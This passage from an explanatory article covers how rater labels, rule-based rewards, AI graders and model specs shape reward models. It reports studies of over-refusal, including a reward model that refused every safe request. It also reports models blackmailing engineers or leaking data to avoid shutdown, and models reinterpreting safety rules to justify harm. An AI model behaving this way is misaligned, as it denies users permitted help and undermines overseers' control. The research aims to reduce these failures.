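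This finding is about labels, and Mu and colleagues don't say how many raters did this or whether a trained model went on to recommend the US number to everyone. A US number may be a reasonable bet if the user hasn't mentioned a country. But a rater thinking about the purpose, presumably to connect the person with someone who can help, might have noticed that a foreign number doesn't serve it.

The same paper also traces a trained model's behavior to a gap in the instructions. OpenAI asked raters to collect four responses to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these scores refused every safe request in the evaluation. The instructions called for diverse responses but didn't specify how often the set for a safe request should include a refusal. Only a third of the data for safe requests included one as a bad example, so the reward model was trained on three times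 as many good refusals as bad ones. It learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers, although the safety labels made up only 1% of its training data.

OpenAI fixed this by replacing one of the poorer responses to each safe request in the data with a refusal. The retrained model stopped refusing everything. This case has the best evidence of the four, because researchers changed the data and the behavior changed with it. But the problem was that the data had too few needless refusals, not that raters guessed wrongly about an edge case. Raters may well have given a low score to every needless refusal they saw.

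In a more recent case, a small flaw in a reward affected much more than the feature it was meant for. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the mentions returned in that model even without the personality. A rater's guess that enters the reward could presumably spread in the same way, though a reward signal need not come from such a guess.

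### From a written policy to a reward

Because of their labeling problems, Mu and colleagues took most of the safety judgments away from raters. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards, starts with a written policy that sorts requests into types and specifies how the model should respond to each. Their example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The model should answer a request for criminal advice with a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. A user who wants to self-harm should get a soft refusal, which declines but acknowledges the person's emotional state. The model should comply with everything else, including borderline requests such as classifying a hateful text.

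Researchers then break the policy down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user's values. A set of rules specifies which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. If the policy calls for a hard refusal, for example, a short apology and refusal is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

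An AI grader reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers refined the grader's prompts by hand, using 518 responses they had labeled themselves.

The last step combines these probabilities with the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on helpfulness labels alone:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

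Each $\phi_i$ is a number derived from the grader's answers, usually the probability of one proposition, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with forbidden content. A fitting procedure then adjusted the weights so that each better response scored at least 1 point higher than each worse one. A lead of 0.4 points adds a penalty of 0.6, and a lead of 1 or more adds none.

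OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used the method since GPT-4's launch. It adds that the method suits clear rules better than subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce oversight and amplify biases.

For the dose chart, a grader could answer yes to both "states a dose for a particular person" and "quotes published information word for word". If the rule writers never decided which takes priority, the formula would still add a penalty for one to a bonus for the other, and the model would learn a verdict that nobody had chosen.

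### Whether the rules or the grader made the difference

OpenAI compared three models trained on the same helpfulness labels. One had no safety training, one also trained on human safety labels (with the missing refusals added), and one used Rule-Based Rewards. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The last column comes from a separate automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

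| Safety training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | Free of unsafe content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two percentages, so a model has to do well on both to score highly. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained on human labels, well beyond the margin of error. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the model without safety training, which could be chance, though the WildChat test shows a large difference between those two. The model trained on human labels was the safest in both tests but had the lowest F1 because it refused about 15% of safe requests. A developer who worried far more about unsafe content than needless refusals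 might still prefer it.

The human raters also had precise rules, so the comparison doesn't show that precise rules work better than vague ones. The raters knew OpenAI's policies, had been labeling similar prompts for months, and used detailed scoring guidelines. For instance, a perfect hard refusal should get 7, a wordy one less, and forbidden content 1.

Replacing the raters with an AI grader was one of several changes. The raters condensed the whole policy into a single score, while the grader answered one narrow question at a time. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions than when they rate a response against a long policy. The same may be true of people, since Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules than about one general rule. The human scores were also used to train a reward model, which could learn the wrong lesson from unbalanced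 data, as it did when it rewarded refusals. Rule-Based Rewards skip that step and penalize each needless refusal directly.

Another of OpenAI's experiments suggests that this direct penalty mattered a lot. Adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points. The combined reward still relied on the human labels, so their flaws must have been correctable. Separating the explanations properly would require human raters to answer the same yes-or-no propositions and an AI grader to score whole responses from 1 to 7, but OpenAI reported neither test.

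The grader's ability matters. Average accuracy on the propositions was 44% for the smallest grader, 68% and 75% for the middle two, and 94% for the largest. The researchers measured accuracy on the same responses they used to refine the prompts, so these figures may be slightly too high. Models trained with larger graders also refused fewer safe requests, while their safety stayed about the same.

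A grader can judge propositions accurately and still mistake the type of request, which determines which rules apply. OpenAI's raters and its automated system sorted the same training prompts into the three types. The raters agreed with the automated system on 85% of the prompts it marked as safe to comply with, and they disagreed on the rest before anyone had looked at a response.

### Three AI graders and one model spec

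When a rule doesn't settle a case, an AI grader has to decide it anyway, and another grader may decide differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests that set two values against each other. One request was for a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. After filtering, the researchers had over 300,000 distinct scenarios, which they gave to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each response favored each value, from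 0 to 6, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Three AI graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole spec and judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. By majority vote, all five models broke the spec in 0.7% of the scenarios where their responses were most alike and 9.7% of those where they differed most. In a broader comparison with random scenarios, the rate for high-disagreement scenarios was about five times as high. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different responses all break the spec, the spec may contradict itself. For example, models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to restrict risky information, so every response to a request with both legitimate and dangerous uses can break one rule or the other.

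Chance alone doesn't explain how often the five models failed together. In one sample of high-disagreement scenarios, at least one model failed in 82.1% of scenarios and all five failed in 5.1%. If the models had failed independently at equal rates, all five would have failed together in only about 0.2%. But the same company trained all five, so they may share faults that have nothing to do with the spec. The failures also include responses that graders called "ambiguous", so the rate is higher partly because hard scenarios are hard to grade. Zhang and colleagues say in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog that they can't conclude that gaps in specs are the only reason the models differ.

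The graders' disagreement is more direct evidence of guesswork. Of 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. InstructGPT's human raters agreed 73% of the time on a different task, so the AI graders were not obviously more consistent than humans. However, the researchers had designed these scenarios to be difficult.

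One disagreement closely resembles the dose chart case. A user asked for a bank's formula for assessing loans, and the model said it had no access to any bank's formula but could give a simplified educational example. o3 judged that the response contained financial advice and broke the spec's rule on regulated advice, because it didn't include a disclaimer or recommend a professional. Claude thought the educational example was fine. o3's reading makes sense if the rule is meant to protect people from relying on a chatbot's advice, and Claude's makes sense if it is meant to stop the chatbot from acting as their adviser.

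In another case, the model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen Z slang and emojis. Gemini rated the refusal acceptable because the spec permits polite pushback of the kind a conscientious employee might give, but Claude rated it unacceptable because the spec lets users transform their own material. After reading such cases, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from interpreting the spec differently rather than from oversights.

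### Rewriting the rules

Short principles cause similar trouble. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether real chatbot responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Unanimity is a high bar, since five graders who each gave an odd verdict 10% of the time would disagree on 41% of items. But for two rules, the models disagreed in over 85% of scenarios. One of these rules requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the response is, for example, a soup recipe.

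On average, all five models leaned toward broad readings of the rules. He et al. compare broad reading to interpreting a law by its purpose and narrow reading to following its text. The volunteers in the vehicles-in-the-park experiments gave more weight to wording, so replacing raters with AI graders might change both how edge cases tend to be decided and how often graders agree. The experiments are too different for a firm comparison.

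The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. First, they told every grader to use the same interpretive strategy. This generally reduced disagreement, though which strategies worked depended on the rule. Second, they had a language model rewrite five rules to minimize the entropy of the verdicts, a measure that is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. The interpreters were all one model, following 12 different strategies. Average entropy fell sharply for every rule, in one case from 0.265 to 0.027.

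That rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe arguably breaks the old rule, because it doesn't oppose anything, and complies with the new one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from turning a duty into a prohibition, which ordinary responses satisfy automatically. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts need not match what the rule's author intended.

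Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested that problem with five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubric clauses that the graders disagreed on most. On a dataset of news summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha between graders by 0.069. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses produced almost no gain, so choosing the contested ones helped. But agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' judgments, the rewriting didn't detectably improve either kind of agreement. The graders' alpha there was only 0.375 with the original rubric.

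Rewriting a rubric can also lead graders to agree on the wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested a rubric for deciding which rules an automated checker can verify. It reports that adding boundary rules and worked examples reduced disagreement about regulatory text but moved the graders "away from the answer". On 73 rules for AI agents, the graders disagreed on 33% of items both before and after the additions.

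### What a better grader cannot supply

AI graders have improved quickly, but further improvement may or may not eliminate the guesswork. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two skills that might improve, following a rule and recognizing that the rule doesn't settle the case.

In their example, a student asks how to get to campus. Response A names two options and mentions the cost, while response B picks one option and stays under 12 words. The rubric rewards all four features but doesn't specify their weights. If A's features are worth 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins, so the rubric alone can't determine a winner.

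The researchers gave six open models summaries of such comparisons and told them that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, they had to answer that the case was undetermined. The models made no mistakes on the clear cases but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same response after the two were swapped, that response was the one that won on more criteria, even though the instructions banned majority voting.

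Models that reason before answering almost never failed this way, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. They did much worse when they had to read actual responses and the rubric didn't specify the trade-off. In that setting, GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the extra assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Pan and colleagues conclude that better reasoning improves rule-following but cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric omits.

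They also found a related pattern in individual human raters' scores in MultiPref. When a rater's scores on separate criteria each either favored the same response or were tied, the rater's overall verdict contradicted them only 0.6% of the time. When the researchers used other raters' average scores instead, the contradictions rose to 28.8%. Raters' verdicts therefore closely matched their own scores, and much of the disagreement between raters was about how to score each criterion. An AI grader also has to score each criterion itself, so it can follow the rule for combining scores perfectly and still disagree with the people it replaces.

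Human raters may also share knowledge that never reached the written rules, like the rulings in Anthropic's Slack channel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI graders came closest to human raters where a rubric described something visible in the text. Where a score seemed to depend on the raters' habits or on the population of essays they had in mind, all the language models differed from the human raters in the same direction. The results can't establish whether the cause was literal reading, shared training or a tendency to avoid top scores.

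When the rules don't settle how to grade an answer, AI graders can agree on a reading that none of the human graders hold. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three contested scores on a Thai bar exam question. Each time, one human examiner gave a strict score and two gave high scores, while all three AI graders chose the band in between. The examiners and the AI graders all saw the same omission in the candidate's answer but disagreed about how to categorize it, which the grading regulation didn't specify.

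Some developers use disagreements between models to find gaps in their specifications. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a specification to models from different companies and looking for the sections where they disagree. Models from the same family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a section is clear. A person who knows the specification's purpose can then decide what the disputed sections should say.

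A developer who uses a single grader gets no such warning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a grader has to choose one interpretation of a vague term, such as "legitimate viewpoints" in OpenAI's rubric for political bias. If the grader consistently reads "Do not give medical advice" as a ban on stating doses, all 100 labels for the dose chart will favor the refusal, whereas human raters might have disagreed.

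## How models extend unexplained labels to cases no guideline covered

If all 100 labels for the dose chart favor refusal, the policy will learn to refuse that question. It is less certain what the policy will learn about other questions, because the labels record only which response raters preferred, not why.

### Many rules fit the same labels

Suppose a company trains a reward model on 10,000 pairs of medical responses, all ordinary cases where both possible purposes of "Do not give medical advice" favor the same response. The reward model could fit every label by penalizing either responses that risk a wrong dose or responses that claim a doctor's authority.

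Both models would have scored identically on all 10,000 pairs, so the difference shows up only with new requests. One user asks the model to convert a child's dose of syrup from milliliters to teaspoons. A model that learned to avoid wrong doses should decline, since a mistake could hurt the child, but a model that learned not to pose as a doctor can answer, because anyone can convert units. Another user asks the model to play "Dr. Lee" and explain how vaccines work. The model that avoids wrong doses can answer, but the one that avoids posing as a doctor should decline.

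The labels underdetermine the rule, meaning that more than one rule fits them equally well. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would weigh the two purposes:

$$\frac{P(\text{doses} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{posing} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{doses})}{P(\text{posing})} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{doses})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{posing})}$$

The left side is the odds, given the labels, that the rule is about wrong doses rather than posing as a doctor. It equals the learner's starting odds multiplied by a fraction: how well the first purpose predicts the labels, divided by how well the second does. Both purposes predict ordinary labels equally well, so this fraction is 1, and even 10,000 ordinary labels don't change the odds. A language model's starting odds come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict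 text.

Labels on edge cases can make a learner nearly certain of the purpose behind them, even when raters disagree. Suppose the learner is weighing two possible purposes and assumes that all raters share one of them and label 90% of edge cases as it requires. Each edge-case label then multiplies the odds by 9 in favor of the purpose it fits. If ten labels split 6 to 4, four labels on each side cancel out, and the remaining two raise the odds for the majority's purpose from even to 81 to 1.

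Neural networks don't calculate odds this way, so the numbers are only a guide. But they suggest that pretraining should matter most where the labels don't distinguish between rules, and that a few edge-case labels could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Experiments support both predictions.

In a small demonstration of the problem, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of recorded movements in which a simulated robot handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes (*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*). The label always favored the larger cube, but in the picking task the larger cube was also always red. When the researchers swapped the colors, accuracy on that task fell from 95% to 60%. Reward models that worked from camera images fell from 87% to 17%, so they had mostly learned to prefer red.

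### Equal accuracy, different rewards

Reward models for text can also pass the same test and then score new responses differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the sample of text it trains on. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size. One task used the helpfulness labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

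On new pairs from the same dataset, the largest of these reward models agreed with the crowdworkers 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when reward models picked the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, both for helpfulness and for summaries of Reddit posts.

If the reward models had picked at random from the 16 responses, their picks would have differed 94% of the time, so the models had learned a good deal in common. Some of the responses were probably about equally good, which could explain some of the disagreement. But reward models with different pretraining gave clearly lower scores to each other's top picks. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, as the policy's responses became less like the ones raters had judged.

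Combining the scores of several reward models made the scores more reliable but could not remove errors that all the models shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. If most raters make the same cautious guess about the dose chart, a group of reward models will share that guess too.

These models were tiny by current standards, but *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in larger ones. The researchers examined ten leading open reward models, each built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based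 models to words about relationships, such as "love".

To check that pretraining caused the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training, then stayed about the same. With another dataset, the difference between Llama and Gemma became small only after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

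Scoring one-word answers is an unusual use of a reward model, and few raters would have compared "love" with "freedom", so the test shows what a reward model does when the labels barely address a question. Two companies could buy identical labels and get different behavior on the syrup question because they started from different models.

A reward model can also extend a pattern well beyond the cases its labels covered. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 1,000 synthetic pairs in which the harmful advice won, in areas such as medicine, law and home repair. The models also preferred harmful responses to open-ended general questions. The researchers deliberately made the labels consistently bad, so the result shows how far a reward model may generalize but doesn't show how it would treat a few mistaken guesses.

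### Teaching the explanation first

If pretraining determines what the labels leave undecided, a developer could try to influence the model before training it on any examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a model learns to behave as an assistant from example conversations. In the added stage, it trains on artificial documents that discuss its model spec and the reasons behind it.

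In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to valuing affordable and accessible things, and the other to valuing things associated with American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

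The copies generalized differently from those conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the copy trained on the America documents gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

The researchers also tested more serious behavior. They put models in charge of a company's email and let them discover that the company might replace them. The models could then prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec for this test explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The table shows how often two Qwen models took harmful actions.

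| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The fine-tuning data consisted of simple conversations that did not resemble the email task. The documents helped most when this data was scarce, and with them the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do as well as they did without them. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero harmful actions with or without the documents. Enough good examples may therefore make up for a missing explanation, at least on a test where a near-perfect score is this easy to reach.

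### Reasons compared with sub-rules

Li and colleagues also used language models to run the experiment that seems to be missing from the research on human raters. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead divided each rule into many sub-rules, until it was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

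Adding either reasons or sub-rules reduced harmful actions in the email scenarios. The models' reasoning also showed that training on the bare rules had led them to start reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. Reasons reduced this misuse more than sub-rules did.

| Spec | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5 | Misuse of rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
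| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons have a large advantage over sub-rules on Qwen2.5 but an advantage of only two percentage points on Qwen3, where both additions nearly eliminated the misuse. Li and colleagues conclude that reasons and sub-rules each improve behavior in new situations, so their results are not strong grounds for a developer to choose reasons instead of detailed rules.

The reasons may also have worked partly by persuasion, since Li and colleagues describe them as explaining both why the rules exist and why the model should follow them. Arguments for obeying a rule could reduce attempts to get around it even if they gave no useful guidance on borderline cases. But a company that wants help with the dose chart needs a reason that identifies what the rule protects. Researchers could separate these effects by testing another spec of equal length that urges the model to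 follow the rules without explaining their purpose.

### Replications and a few contrary examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or simply made it more pro-American or thriftier regardless of cheese. For each value they calculated an interaction, where $T$ measures how strongly a model shows the value:

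$$I = [T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{cheese only})] - [T(\text{documents only}) - T(\text{neither})]$$

The interaction is positive if the documents make more difference to a model that also trains on the cheese conversations.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
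| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, Gemma's on America was marginal, and the other five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version once, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Still, the original result seems to hold for some models and some values rather than for language models in general.

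The email result held up better. When Baines and colleagues tested the models Li and colleagues had released, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 3% of cases and Qwen3 in 11%, close to the published figures. They then replaced some of the good example conversations with ones that contradicted the spec. With 2% contrary examples, their own version of Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time, up from 6%. A version without the documents did so 65% of the time. With 20% contrary examples, the model with the documents reached 67%, about the same as Qwen2.5's rate before any of this training. Qwen3's rate rose more slowly.

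Another of their experiments more closely resembles the medical rule, with its two purposes. Models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter that shared out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. Before fine-tuning, one copy of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, just as both purposes of the medical rule lead to the same response in ordinary cases.

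In tests on voyages where the two motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive, charter-following fell to 13% in the first copy and profit-seeking fell to 46% in the second.

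Talking with the model did not reveal the change. The copy that now mostly failed to follow the charter could still recite it, and endorsed it about as often as the copy that followed it. Similarly, if a company asked its model what the medical rule was for, the model might give the intended answer even if it acted on the other purpose.

Explanations also did little to make models follow some rules that the examples never demonstrated. In one test, every example followed the charter, but only five of its seven clauses affected the outcome. After training on documents about the whole charter, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two clauses 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 37% of the time, up from 26%. In a separate test, models were first trained on documents about an invented version of Python. Fine-tuning them on examples that used four of its unusual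 rules made them less likely to follow four others that the documents had also described.

The effect of charter documents also depended on the training method. With a newer Gemma model, they raised charter-following by 34% when the model learned by imitating examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. RLHF also uses reinforcement learning, though with a reward model's scores instead of the checkable answers in this experiment.

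Baines and colleagues caution that they ran most conditions only once and that developers may have better methods than the public ones they copied. Their replication also didn't repeat the comparison of reasons with sub-rules, so the evidence for that result still comes from the original study.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents depicting AIs that behaved either well or badly, then trained them to reason about mathematics and code. The two groups of models gave different answers to multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but mostly behaved alike on more realistic tests. This is weak evidence against the method Li and colleagues used, because the documents told stories about AIs in general rather than explaining a spec, and no safety training followed them. It does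 suggest that influence from before fine-tuning can fade during later training.

### Examples with and without reasoning

Developers can also put reasons into the examples themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios, averaged across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

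The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced misbehavior only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test. The researchers then gave the model additional instructions when generating responses, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the model more often discussed its values and ethical obligations. Training on the best set reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

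Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The better examples may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations, which might explain it. In a sample with the added instructions, the model also planned to challenge an unfair evaluation through proper channels, while in a sample without them, the model focused on the immediate task.

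A seemingly unrelated dataset, in which *users* faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, worked just as well with far less text. Misbehavior fell to about 1% with this data, but was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more than later models in situations far from its training.

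The researchers also tried using Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF training, to select which responses to train on. This worked even less well than keeping every response that avoided the unethical option. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behavior in this setting. This is the failure to expect if the model was trained mostly on ordinary chats, because those labels would underdetermine how it scores other cases. But the researchers don't describe the labels, so the failure can't be traced to human raters or their guidelines.

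Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary conversations, while the test gave the model tools and a task. They argue that the model, with little relevant safety training, relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

The researchers offer three pieces of evidence for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior without any other change. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness also reduced misbehavior, which counts against the idea that this kind of training had caused the problem. The result from the stories is the least conclusive,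 since a remedy can work without addressing the cause. The explanation also fits Christian and colleagues' finding that differences from pretraining remained in reward models after training on identical labels.

Models may learn to behave well in new settings even without explicit reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the areas covered in training and persisted when users tried to undermine them. Varied situations can rule out many mistaken rules, since a rule that fits examples from health, science and coding is less likely to depend on a quirk of one field.

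### From models back to raters

In their experiments, Li, Kutasov and their colleagues put reasons into text that the model itself trained on. A rater's understanding of a rule normally stays with the rater, so these experiments don't show that telling raters the purpose of a rule would make the trained model behave better in new cases.

Suppose the company tells every rater that the medical rule exists to prevent wrong doses. The raters will label the 10,000 ordinary pairs the same way as before, so those labels will teach the reward model nothing new about the rule's purpose. The explanation can affect the reward model only if the dataset includes edge cases, such as the syrup conversion, that raters label differently because of it.

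The trading experiment suggests that a few such labels could have a large effect. But all 164 contrary examples pointed the same way, and the model learned by imitation, without a reward model. Raters who guess at a guideline's purpose will label edge cases in conflicting ways. The closest test of such mixed labels was another version of the experiment, in which 10% of the examples favored the charter, 10% favored profit and the rest fit both. This mix weakened whichever motive the documents had taught. Neither version shows what a reward model would do with a 60–40 split on the dose chart, or how the resulting policy would treat the syrup question.

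Recording each rater's reasons could get around this. When Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each label and trained the reward model to base its preference on that reason, accuracy after the color swap rose from 60% to 82% without camera images and from 17% to 71% with them. Without images, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the labels had reasons. The results also depended on how the reward model used the reasons, since a simpler method with the same reasons scored only 62% without images and 29% with them.

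Those reasons were always correct, and a program supplied them. Human raters might invent a justification after choosing by instinct.

The model experiments covered a narrow range of behavior, mainly involving cheese, trading voyages, an invented programming language and AIs facing replacement. Language models or programs wrote most of the training examples, so the examples contained few of the slips and changes of mind found in human labels. None of these studies varied the guideline given to human raters or measured how raters' disagreement about a rule's purpose affects a model's behavior in cases the raters never labeled.

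Researchers could measure that link by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which groups of raters receive the medical rule with different reasons or none. They would train a separate reward model and policy on each group's labels, then test the policies on requests that no rater had seen, such as the syrup conversion and "Dr. Lee". If policies learn the rule's purpose from the labels, those from the two groups given reasons should give opposite answers to each request. If all the policies behave alike, pretraining probably determined their answers. The researchers would need to repeat the training with several base models and random seeds, because reward models can differ on new responses even when trained on identical labels.

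The researchers would also need a comparison for the group that received no reason. If the policy trained on its labels behaved erratically, the cause might be conflicting interpretations or just inconsistent labels. The researchers could take labels from a group that knew the reason, reverse some at random until agreement was as low as in the group that didn't, and train another policy on those. A difference between the two policies would be evidence that a policy's behavior depends on why raters disagree as well as how often.
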